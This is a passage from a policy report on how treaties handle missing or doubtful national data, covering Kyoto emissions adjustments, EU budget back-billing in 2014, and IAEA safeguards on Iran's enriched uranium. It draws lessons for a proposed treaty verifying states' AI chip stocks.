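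In November 2025 the committee recommended that the parties suspend all trade in HCFCs with North Korea. The North Korean government blames a lack of technical and financial help, and UN agencies confirm that Security Council sanctions make projects there essentially impossible. A compute treaty that ties extra time to outside help would face the same difficulty with any state under sanctions, and export controls on chips could also stop technicians from working there. Such a state would need another way to prove its figures, for example through inspections by a country that both it and the technical body accept.

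## The Kyoto Protocol: cautious estimates in place of missing emissions data

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, was stricter about missing data than the Montreal Protocol, which let some countries keep temporary status for years without reporting anything. If a country left emissions out of its accounts and did not fix the problem, expert reviewers added their own estimate. They made it unfavourable so that the country would probably not gain from the omission.

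### Why the inventory mattered

The Protocol capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most developed countries from 2008 to 2012. Each cap was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. It received this amount as allowances and could sell any it did not need. If it emitted more, it had to buy allowances or earn credits from projects abroad.

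A country's statisticians calculate its total emissions in an annual inventory because nobody can measure them directly. They mostly multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For coal power, they multiply the tonnes of coal that power stations burn by the carbon dioxide each tonne releases.

A country's base-year inventory set its cap, and its later inventories showed whether it had stayed within that cap. A government could therefore appear to meet its target by overstating its base-year emissions or understating later ones. It could also sell the allowances it seemed not to need. The buyer would then emit more, and total emissions would exceed what the treaty allowed.

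### From a gap to a replacement figure

Article 5.2 of the Protocol requires countries to use methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, and calls for adjustments where they don't. The detailed procedure is in Decision 20/CMP.1, part of the *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the Protocol belongs. The UNFCCC secretariat organised the reviews.

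Reviewers could adjust a figure only if the data were incomplete, the country had departed from the IPCC's methods, or it had explained its figures too poorly for anyone to check them.

The country always had a chance to fix the problem before the reviewers calculated an adjustment. The reviewers had 25 weeks from the inventory's due date to list the problems, and the country then had six weeks to respond and send revised estimates. If problems remained, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate adjustments and send a draft report, and the country had four more weeks to accept or reject them. These periods add up to 43 weeks. At its 2025 pace, the world's stock of AI compute would grow almost two and a half times in that period.

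Reviewers were generally supposed to try five methods in order:

1. Use the IPCC's simplest standard method, which multiplies the activity by a default emission factor.
2. Extend the trend in the country's own earlier estimates.
3. Extend that trend with the help of a related indicator, such as population or GDP.
4. Infer the figure from another gas or source in the same inventory.
5. Take the average emission rate of similar countries and scale it by such an indicator.

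If the country had a reliable series with no more than two years missing, the guidance favoured a simple extension of the trend.

Reviewers preferred the country's own data, as long as those data had not caused the problem. Otherwise they used international databases, such as those of the International Energy Agency. They were not supposed to spend much time searching for national data that the government had not supplied, so a government that wanted a better figure had to find the evidence itself.

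When reviewers compared a country with similar ones, they were supposed to use only countries whose relevant data had passed review without adjustment. A technical body that estimates a state's chip stock from its neighbours' declarations would need a similar restriction, because one state's false declaration could otherwise distort the estimate for another.

### How cautious the estimates were

Reviewers multiplied their estimate by a conservativeness factor:

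adjusted estimate = reviewers' estimate × conservativeness factor

The factor is below 1 for base-year emissions, which lowers the country's cap, and above 1 for emissions from 2008 to 2012, which uses up more of the cap. In both cases the error is likely to count against the country.

The size of the factor depends on how uncertain that kind of estimate usually is. Most of the uncertainty ranges come from the IPCC, and experts supplied the rest. The UNFCCC sorts them into five bands:

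| Uncertainty of the estimate | Value assigned to the band | Factor for the base year | Factor for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of a log-normal distribution. This is a lopsided curve that suits emissions because they cannot fall below zero but can be far higher than expected. All the factors in the last column fit the formula

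factor = (1 + u)^0.344

where u is the value assigned to the band, written as a decimal. The exponent is 0.674 ÷ 1.96, the distance from the middle of a normal curve to its 75th percentile divided by the distance to the top of its 95 percent range. With an uncertainty of 40 percent, the factor is 1.4^0.344, or 1.12. The base-year factor is 1 divided by this, or 0.89.

Suppose a country leaves out the methane that its cattle produce when they digest food. The reviewers find 2 million cattle in an international database and assume 60 kilograms of methane per animal, which gives 120,000 tonnes a year. The Protocol counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the estimate is 2.52 million tonnes. The official tables give this source factors of 0.89 and 1.12:

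- base year: 2.52 × 0.89 = 2.24 million tonnes
- a year from 2008 to 2012: 2.52 × 1.12 = 2.82 million tonnes

If the gap appeared in every inventory and the country's target was 92 percent, the factors would raise its yearly emissions estimates by a total of 1.5 million tonnes over the five years and lower its cap by 1.3 million tonnes. Together, these changes would leave the country about 2.8 million tonnes less room to emit under the cap.

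Reviewers adjusted only the part of a calculation that was wrong. If the country had used a good emission factor but a bad cattle count, they would replace the count and multiply the new figure by only 1.02, because animal numbers are fairly easy to establish. A government could therefore reduce the penalty by documenting as much of its calculation as possible.

An adjustment was not supposed to help the country, so if the reviewers' figure for a year from 2008 to 2012 was lower than the country's own, the country's figure was kept. In exceptional cases, reviewers could replace the standard factor if they considered it too harsh or not cautious enough, but they had to explain why.

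The factors still left some incentive to hide emissions. The 75th percentile leaves one chance in four that the true figure is higher than the adjusted one. A government that knows its emissions may know when this is the case, and it would then gain by not reporting them. A state that knows it has more AI chips than outsiders suspect would have the same incentive.

To be cautious, a compute treaty that capped growth as a percentage of a baseline would need a low estimate of the baseline and a high estimate of the current stock.

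### When missing data cost the right to trade

A country with large data gaps could also lose the right to trade allowances. Decision 15/CMP.1, which the UNFCCC published alongside the adjustment rules, sets the limits. A country failed the reporting requirements for trading in any of these cases:

- It submitted its inventory more than six weeks late.
- It left out a source that had made up at least 7 percent of its emissions in the latest reviewed inventory that included the source.
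- Adjustments raised its total for any year by more than 7 percent.
- The yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the commitment period.
- Reviewers adjusted the same major source, worth at least 2 percent of emissions, three years in a row. The country was exempt if it had asked for help before 2008 and was receiving it.

These limits overlap. If a country leaves out a source that produces 6 of its 100 million tonnes, the omission is below the limit for a missing source. But the country has reported only 94 million tonnes, and with a factor of 1.12 the reviewers add 6.72 million, or 7.1 percent of the reported total. That is over the yearly limit for adjustments, so the country loses its right to trade. The cumulative limit covers smaller gaps that persist. Adjustments of 5 percent a year would stay within the yearly limit, but their sum would exceed 20 percent in the fifth year.

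To be eligible, a country also needed a national system for preparing its inventory. On 1 November 2010, 36 countries could trade, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2010). Croatia could not, because it had two unresolved compliance questions. Bulgaria had become eligible 16 months after submitting its initial report, but it lost that status in June 2010. The 16-month rule prevented a slow review from keeping a country out of the market indefinitely.

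A compute treaty could have a similar sanction. It might bar a state from buying AI chips from other members while its register had large gaps, even if its tier was still unknown.

### Slovakia's dispute

A country that rejected an adjustment could have the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee decide the matter. The branch had 12 weeks to decide and could ask experts for advice. By March 2013 it had considered only one such dispute, involving Slovakia, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft working arrangements relating to the consideration by the enforcement branch* (2013).

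The UNFCCC's *Decision on a Disagreement Whether to Apply Adjustments to Inventories* (2012) describes how reviewers visited Slovakia in August 2011 and recommended 14 adjustments to its emissions figures for 2008 and 2009. Nine were for road transport. Slovakia had calculated these emissions with a computer model called COPERT IV but had not explained the values it put into the model.

The other five were for industrial gases in products such as foam, fire extinguishers and inhalers. Slovakia had reported that these emissions did not occur. The reviewers thought some of them probably did, because most developed countries, including neighbours with similar economies, had the relevant activities.

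Together, the adjustments raised Slovakia's emissions by 0.8 percent in each year, from 48.20 to 48.59 million tonnes in 2008 and from 43.39 to 43.74 million in 2009. These increases were far below the limits for trading.

At a hearing in July 2012, Slovakia explained how it had used the transport model. Two experts invited by the branch, one of whom had been on the review team, advised that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary, and the branch dropped them. Slovakia had also objected that the industrial adjustments ignored its national circumstances. The experts said these could be taken into account if Slovakia explained them adequately, and Slovakia then accepted all five industrial adjustments. The branch reached its decision less than nine weeks after it learned of the dispute.

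The experts said Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly. They also saw the adjustments as a sign of a structural problem in Slovakia's national system, particularly in its data collection. The review team had found weak leadership and a heavy reliance on outside experts, who obtained much of the data through personal contacts. In its *Final Decision* (UNFCCC, 2012), the branch declared Slovakia in breach of the rules on national systems and gave it three months to submit a plan for fixing its system, but Slovakia kept its right to trade.

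The dispute over industrial gases is a useful precedent for handling states that report having no AI chips. A technical body could question such a report if similar countries all had chips.

In 2013 governments added a rule for disputes over adjustments. Within seven days of receiving a review report that contains such a dispute, the committee's bureau must ask the secretariat to notify the enforcement branch, according to the UNFCCC.

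### Replacing an adjusted figure

Adjustments for the years 2008 to 2012 were provisional. A country could submit a revised estimate at any time until it sent its inventory for 2012, which was due in 2014. If reviewers accepted the revised estimate, it replaced theirs; otherwise, the country could go to the Compliance Committee again. The secretariat recorded each adjustment separately from the country's own figure, so it could remove the adjustment without redoing the rest of the accounts.

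This retroactive correction was fairly simple because countries did not have to settle their accounts until the five years were over, when the secretariat compared each country's total emissions with the allowances it had set aside. The UN, by contrast, bills its members every year.

The rules for base-year adjustments were much stricter. Once the Protocol's procedures had fixed a country's cap, the country could no longer replace an adjusted base-year figure, even with better data. Reopening the cap would have changed the number of allowances after trading had begun. Fixing the cap avoided this, but it also meant that a low estimate used to fill a gap in base-year data reduced the country's allowances for all five years.

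A compute treaty could let a state correct its current chip count at any time but set a firm deadline for correcting its baseline. However, if the treaty had blocked a state from buying chips because of a bad estimate, correcting the estimate would not recover the lost time.

### Whether the threat improved the data

There seems to be no published total of adjustments, so it is hard to know how often reviewers made them. Countries apparently solved most problems before they became formal disputes. By November 2010 the UNFCCC had published 38 reviews of countries' initial reports, and only three contained unresolved compliance questions. The secretariat said this was because governments had been able to fix potential problems during the review. Some of the other 35 reviews may still have included adjustments that the country accepted.

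Decision 20/CMP.1 describes adjustments as an incentive for countries to report complete and accurate data, and adds that they do not replace a country's duty to make its own estimates. The GHG Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* also describes them as an incentive, but the institute trains the reviewers, so it is not a neutral judge of their work.

Slovakia's case supports this view, because the country satisfactorily explained its transport figures only after the reviewers had adjusted them. But Slovakia was also facing a public finding of non-compliance and questions about its national system, which may have mattered more than an adjustment of less than 1 percent.

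*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* estimates that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year, including the secretariat's time, or nearly 100 days for each of the 41 submissions in 2010. That year, the secretariat warned that calculating adjustments took so long that reviewers might miss their deadlines. The system was therefore practical only if most countries corrected their own data.

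### Weak statistics and evasion

Cautious estimates can penalize a country for having a weak statistical office as well as for hiding emissions. The enforcement branch did not find that Slovakia had concealed anything, but the standard factors would have been the same in a case of concealment.

The factors can even penalize an honest country more than one that withholds data. A government that deliberately leaves out carbon dioxide from its power stations receives a factor of 1.06 for the missing estimate, while one that cannot estimate nitrous oxide from the same kind of power station receives 1.37. The difference depends on how well scientists understand the two gases, not on either government's conduct. The limits on trading partly correct for this, because a country that leaves out a very large source is likely to exceed them.

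In defence of the system, a country had several chances to correct its data before an adjustment and could replace most adjusted figures afterwards. It could also ask the committee's facilitative branch for help. If reviewers had used their central estimate with no margin, a government would have gained, and other countries would have lost, when it left out a source whose true emissions it knew to be above that estimate.

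This defence is reasonable for the yearly figures but weaker for the base year, because a country that later improved its statistics could not recover the allowances it had lost. The defence also holds only if governments can produce better data when they try. Kyoto's caps applied to industrialised countries, most of which had well-established statistical offices. A compute treaty would probably include much poorer states, so it should help them with their registers before adding a margin to their estimates.

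Fairness also depends on reviewers treating similar data gaps alike. According to the UNFCCC, governments had noted by 2008 that reviewers needed to apply the adjustment guidance consistently.

In 2015 the Protocol's members adopted further rules on reviews and adjustments for its second commitment period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The Paris Agreement, adopted the same year, kept national inventories and expert reviews but dropped the reviewers' power to replace a country's figures with their own.

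## EU budget contributions: charging states for past errors

European Union members pay into the EU budget every month, whereas Kyoto's members settled their accounts only after five years. Even so, the EU later corrects its members' past payments. In 2014 it corrected more than a decade of contributions at once, and the United Kingdom had about six weeks to pay a net bill of €2.1 billion.

### Paying on a forecast

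Most of the EU's revenue comes from contributions based on gross national income (GNI), the measure the UN also uses. In 2021 these contributions came to €116 billion, about two-thirds of the total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog calls for more focused checks of payments to budget*. The rate that year was 0.84 percent of each member's GNI.

Members start paying before anyone knows their income for the year, so the first payments depend on forecasts. WiredGov's *Revision of Member States' GNI Contribution* (2014), a copy of a European Commission question-and-answer sheet, describes the process at the time. Each May, the Commission and the members agreed on an estimate of every member's income for the following year. In the autumn they met again to compare the previous year's estimate with the actual figure and account for revisions to older years. Members then had to pay any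 correction on the first working day of December.

National statistical offices supply the figures, Eurostat (the EU's statistical office) checks them, and the Commission works out what each member owes, with no vote on the corrections. The Commission has no discretion to change or ignore the checked figures, according to Jacek Dominik, then the EU's budget commissioner (*Jacek Dominik's Statement On The Revision Of Member States' Gross National Income*, 2014).

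The Commission charges each member for the income it had left out, then returns the extra money to all members in proportion to their income, because the budget has not grown. Suppose that two members each reported an income of €100 billion and paid 1 percent. After revisions, the first has an income of €110 billion and the second €102 billion, so they owe another €100 million and €20 million. When the Commission returns the €120 million, the first gets €62 million and the second €58 million. Overall, the correction leaves the first paying €38 million more and the second €38 million less, even though both had reported too little income.

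### How old years stay open

A year normally closes after four years, and later revisions to a member's income no longer change what it owed. But according to the House of Commons Library, which does research for British MPs, Eurostat can place a reservation on the data if it disagrees with how a member measured its income. The year then stays open until the member fixes the problem and Eurostat lifts the reservation.

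By 2014 many years were still open to correction, according to the Danish government's answer to its parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget, 2014). Eurostat had checked the data in two rounds, covering 1995 to 2001 and 2002 to 2009. Most countries still had reservations going back to 2002, and a few reservations went back to 1995. General reservations covered 2010 to 2013 and were to stay in place until another round of checks ended.

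A general reservation protects the other members against errors that nobody has found yet. But a government can't be sure what it owes for any of the years the reservation covers, even if its statistics are good. A compute treaty that charged fees by chip stock could copy the reservation but require the technical body to name the doubtful figure, such as imports through one port. The state could then estimate how large a correction to expect.

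### The 2014 corrections

In 2014 the members and Eurostat resolved many of the old reservations together. Statistical offices had collected better data on parts of their economies, and most found that national income had been higher than they had reported. Núñez Ferrer (2014), in *What Cameron should have known*, gives the upward revisions for 2010, 2011 and 2012 as 3.3, 3.0 and 3.9 percent for the UK, and 8.1, 5.2 and 5.3 percent for the Netherlands. Luxembourg revised its income down by more than 3 percent for each of those years. European countries were also adopting a new accounting standard, ESA 2010, but it did not affect the bills.

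The European Commission presented the results to budget officials on 17 October. The table gives some of the provisional amounts from its *Information note for Member States on VAT and GNI balances* (2014). These amounts also include small corrections to contributions based on value added tax.

| Member | Correction owed (€ million) | Share of the money returned (€ million) | Result (€ million) |
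|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,616.5 | 1,491.2 | Pays 2,125.3 |
| Netherlands | 1,103.4 | 460.7 | Pays 642.7 |
| Italy | 1,502.3 | 1,162.2 | Pays 340.1 |
| Greece | 222.0 | 132.6 | Pays 89.4 |
| Denmark | −125.7 | 195.7 | Receives 321.4 |
| Germany | 1,359.0 | 2,138.2 | Receives 779.2 |
| France | 562.3 | 1,578.6 | Receives 1,016.3 |

Germany and France had also reported too little income, but their shares of the returned money were larger than their corrections. Across all 28 members, the corrections came to €9.5 billion. The Commission planned to return about €420 million more than that because customs revenue had been higher than expected.

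Dominik defended the British bill by saying the money would go to countries such as Greece, Portugal and Ireland. Each was due a share of the returned money, but according to the Commission's own table, Greece and Ireland paid more than they got back, and Portugal gained only €0.5 million overall. France and Germany gained the most.

### Why the bill was a surprise

The British Treasury had some warning. It knew in May 2014 that revisions could change contributions as far back as 1995, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2015). In July the UK's statistical office told the Treasury that the process had started.

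The Treasury still could not calculate the bill, because it depended on every other member's revisions as well as the UK's. The Treasury official Mark Bowman told MPs that those figures came together only in October, according to the Treasury Committee's *Revisions to the UK's EU Budget Contribution* (2014). Nobody expected the meeting on 17 October to be important, so the UK sent a junior official. Senior Treasury staff heard about the bill on 21 October, the finance minister George Osborne on the 22nd and the prime minister David Cameron on the 23rd. The Financial Times had the figures that evening. Osborne said that France and Germany had not known about their refunds either.

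The Commission could have warned governments earlier in the year, but with less accurate numbers. A rough range would probably have been enough for them to set some money aside. A technical body could publish such a range for as long as a state's figures are in doubt.

The bill was also large because errors had accumulated from 2002 to 2013. Spread evenly over those 12 years, the UK's €3.6 billion would have been about €300 million a year, before subtracting its share of the returned money. Núñez Ferrer puts the net bill at 0.1 percent of British national income, a modest sum for a government with a few years to plan for it.

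### Changing the rules after the bill

Cameron called the demand unacceptable. On 7 November, two weeks after he learned of it, EU finance ministers asked the Commission to draft a change to the payment rules. Their request, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions on the budgetary issues in the current year* (2014), cited the size of the corrections and the short time before the deadline.

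The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1377/2014* (2014) lets members postpone payment until the first working day of the following September. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The member's own correction is more than two months' worth of its normal contributions.
- The corrections for all members together are more than half a month's worth of everyone's contributions.

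The member must apply before the December deadline and name its payment dates, and it pays interest only if it misses those dates. Under the old rules, a late payer owed interest at two percentage points above the base rate, and the rate rose by a quarter of a point for each month of delay. On the UK's gross bill of £2.87 billion, the two points alone would have cost about £4.8 million a month.

Because of the second condition, members with small bills could also postpone payment. Seven members postponed: Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Italy, Malta, Slovenia and the UK. According to the European Commission's *Amending Letter to the Draft Amending Budget N°6/2014* (2014), they held back €5.4 billion of the €9.5 billion due. France postponed €525 million although it was owed the largest net refund of any member.

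The countries waiting for refunds bore the cost of the delay. The cut in members' 2014 contributions shrank from €9.9 billion to €4.5 billion, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the European Parliament's work. France and Germany had to agree to this, and Osborne told MPs that both were constructive.

Ministers did not adopt the regulation until 18 December, more than two weeks after the payments were due, so they made it retroactive. A committee of the European Parliament complained that countries which had gained from low income figures were now reluctant to pay on time. The EU's auditors accepted that the sums were exceptional but warned that postponing payment did not address governments' uncertainty over future bills, according to the European Parliament's *System of the European Communities' own resources* (2014).

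### What the UK paid

Osborne announced that he had halved the bill. The UK had a long-standing rebate because it paid much more into the EU budget than it got back, and the rebate grew when its contributions did. HM Treasury's *Committee scrutiny correspondence*, from December 2014, lists a gross payment of £2.9 billion, less £1.2 billion as the UK's share of the returned money and about £850 million in extra rebate. That left about £850 million to pay.

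The Treasury Committee did not accept that negotiation had halved the bill, because EU law already set out how to calculate the rebate and adjust it when income data changed. The committee found possible doubt only in a rule that seemed to limit adjustments to the previous four years, and this could have affected only the rebate on contributions from before 2010. It thought the real achievement was the interest-free delay, and that Osborne had distracted attention from it.

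Even specialists found the rules hard to follow. Three days before the ministers met, Núñez Ferrer wrote that the €2.1 billion already included the rebate, but the Treasury's later figures show that it did not. Dominik had promised the UK a rebate on the additional payments in his written statement of 27 October, but Osborne told MPs that the commissioner never spoke those words aloud.

The UK paid £0.4 billion in July 2015 and £2.4 billion in September, according to official figures relayed by the British MP Redwood in *How much extra did the UK have to pay the EU?*. After deducting the returned money and the rebate, officials then forecast a final cost of £0.9 billion.

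### Whether back-billing works

Correcting every open year takes away most of what a government could gain by reporting too little. Under the UN's fixed three-year scale, a state with a low figure keeps the savings, while in the EU it has to pay them back later. In the 2014 dispute, the British government won more time but still had to pay the whole correction.

A member that underpaid still gained a little after repaying, because the EU charged interest on late payment of a correction but not on the original underpayment. A member that underpaid in 2002 and settled in 2014 in effect had an interest-free loan for 12 years. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the repayment would have been worth about a fifth less than the original debt. Nobody showed that the UK had reported low figures on purpose, but a government that did so would benefit in the same way.

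The four-year limit leaves a larger gap. If Eurostat misses an error and places no reservation, the member keeps the money for good, so recovering it depends on Eurostat's checks. In December 2013, ten months before the British bill, the EU's auditors urged the Commission to focus its checks on the largest parts of national income and those where the data might be weak, according to EU Reporter's *Improvements needed in checks on data for member states' budget contributions*. The Commission agreed it needed to act.

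The European Court of Auditors' *Verification of Gross National Income for financing the EU budget* (2022) later examined the round of checks that ran from 2016 to 2019. The Court's *GNI-based payments to EU budget* found that Eurostat had done well overall at finding the serious risks, but did not always check them first or start with the riskiest countries. The order matters because each year a doubtful figure stays unresolved adds another year of error to the eventual bill.

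Dominik had promised in 2014 that the Commission would review the deadlines, especially the problem of large payments at the end of a budget year. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 609/2014* (September 2015) proposed further changes to the payment rules. Dominik had also predicted that later corrections would be small again. The 2015 budget still contained €7.1 billion in corrections, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but this probably includes the €5.4 billion that the seven members had postponed. If so, new corrections were only about €1.7 billion.

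The EU could correct past contributions in 2014 because the members owed each other money. A euro that the UK should have paid in 2002 was still useful to France in 2015, and interest could have made up for the wait. Even statistics that arrived years late could still be used to divide the cost correctly.

The Commission's warning was useful to governments only if it came in time for them to plan. It told them in mid-October about a bill due on 1 December, and the members had to change the law to get the time they needed. A compute treaty could collect unpaid fees from a state years later, but a state that failed to give advance notice, for example of moving a large number of chips, could not make up for it afterwards.

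## Nuclear safeguards: reduced duties and unverified stockpiles

The EU could recover contributions more than a decade late because the money still had value. Nuclear inspectors have much less time, because a government may be turning unaccounted-for uranium into a weapon. Some governments also have military reasons to hide their nuclear material, which makes it a closer analogy for AI compute than national income or refrigerants.

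Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. A Board of Governors from 35 member states oversees the agency and can find a state in breach.

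### Reduced duties for states with little material

Many states have no reactor and hardly any uranium, so full inspections there would achieve little. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures in a state's safeguards agreement. By September 2005, 76 states had one in force, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*.

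The protocol is in effect a light tier with a numerical boundary. To qualify under the original text, a state could have no nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or fuel plant. It also had to stay within the limits in paragraph 37 of the agency's model agreement:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with more than 0.5 percent uranium-235
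- 20 tonnes of uranium more depleted than that
- 20 tonnes of thorium

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. More dangerous material counts more toward the one-kilogram limit. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so 1.7 kilograms at 60 percent reaches the limit. Below 20 percent, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment, so a state can have about 99 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent. The two formulas give the same result at 20 percent, which avoids a jump like the one in the UN's low-income discount.

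The IAEA had few means of checking that a state was within these limits, because the original protocol suspended both the state's duty to send an initial report of its nuclear material and the inspections that could have tested that report. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that the agency in effect granted a protocol whenever it had no information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

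In 2005 the agency's head asked the Board for a remedy, and the Board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, according to the IAEA. That September the Board decided to keep the protocol but change its terms. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (IAEA, 2006) contains the new version.

| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A state within the limits, with no nuclear material in a facility | A state within the limits that has no facility and has not decided to build one |
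| Initial report of all nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
| Notice of a new facility | Before nuclear material enters it | As soon as the state decides to build it |

A state with the revised protocol can combine its routine reports into one annual report, so its duties are still light. A light compute tier would need the same minimum: one full register at the start, notice of any large data centre when the government approves it, and a right for inspectors to visit.

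The Board's decision did not change the protocols already in force, so the agency had to exchange letters with each government. A state that did not agree kept its old terms. On 30 June 2025, almost 20 years after the decision, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Drafters of a compute treaty could avoid this delay by letting the parties update the light tier's terms for everyone at once.

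Saudi Arabia was probably the most important state to give up the original protocol in recent years. It had been building a small research reactor in Riyadh, and the original protocol let it keep its reduced duties until nuclear material entered the building. It could not switch to the revised protocol, which excludes any state with a planned facility. It rescinded its protocol between July 2024 and June 2025, so its full safeguards agreement now applies. In the same period, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia moved to the revised protocol.

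Saudi Arabia moved to the heavier duties voluntarily, after years of construction. A compute treaty with similar rules could leave a state in the light tier while it built a very large data centre, as long as the chips had not arrived.

### The last estimate of Iran's uranium

Iran never qualified for a small quantities protocol, and it had a large stock of enriched uranium when inspectors lost access. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

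The IAEA's last estimate is for 13 June. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the agency based it on information that Iran supplied up to 12 June, inspectors' earlier checks, and the past operating records of Iran's plants. Staff used the records to estimate how much the plants had produced since the last check.

| Enriched uranium, 13 June 2025 | Kilograms |
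|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Uranium hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Centrifuges enrich uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent matter most, because most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons is already done. This material contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so Iran could make about ten if it enriched the material further.

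Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the other 8, less than 2 percent of the total, were estimated. The figure for that one day was far more certain than any outside estimate of China's chips.

### What the agency told its members

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged.

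Inspectors did not get into the bombed sites, and Iran did not send the required report on the uranium there. On 20 November the Board demanded precise information and full access "without delay" (IAEA (2025)). Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that 19 of the 35 members voted in favour. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

The agency's warnings became more serious in 2026. In January it told Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the declared uranium. Iran answered that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 6 February the agency said satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran again cited the attacks.

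By late February, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the previous June, except a power plant under construction, according to Newsday. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped all its checks in Iran. It resumed them in June at only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The June report repeated the 2025 figures but stated that the agency could give no information on the stockpile's current "size, composition or whereabouts". The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, complained that the report included much less information about the uranium's location than the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. In March, for example, he said the agency believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels.

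The agency may have wanted to keep this belief separate from findings that inspectors had verified. A technical body could publish both under different labels, so that members have a best guess but don't mistake it for verified data.

The IAEA's latest report, from 13 November 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

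In November, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

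The Isfahan plant shows why a treaty should require early notice. The IAEA wants states to submit a new plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped following that rule in 2021, and an older version normally requires the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. A small state with the revised protocol is therefore formally required to announce a planned plant earlier than Iran does in practice.

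### Continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of what has happened to nuclear material since inspectors last measured it. Inspectors maintain this record with seals, cameras and regular visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can usually rely on the previous measurement without opening the container. If the record has a gap, the measurement shows only what was in the container when it was measured.

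In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, so by the November report it had missed about 17 checks.

The old figure for Iran's uranium stock becomes less reliable each month because Iran has had more time to move the containers or enrich their contents. Uranium-235 decays too slowly to change the stock much. The agency has not had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it also doesn't know how many machines Iran has or how fast they could work.

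Further enrichment could make the stockpile look smaller while making it more dangerous. If Iran enriched all 440.9 kilograms from 60 to 90 percent, it would have no 60 percent material left and at most 294 kilograms of 90 percent material, a drop in weight of at least a third.

A new measurement would not fully restore the record. If inspectors eventually found 400 kilograms, they would still have to work out whether the other 41 had leaked away in the bombing, were still under rubble or had been moved to a secret site. Similarly, a recount of AI chips after a long gap could establish how many chips a state has, but not what the state trained with them in the meantime.

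Compute figures would also go out of date as states bought more chips, and seals and cameras at known data centres would not reveal new data centres. A technical body should therefore show the date of the last check beside every figure.

### When the agency draws no conclusion

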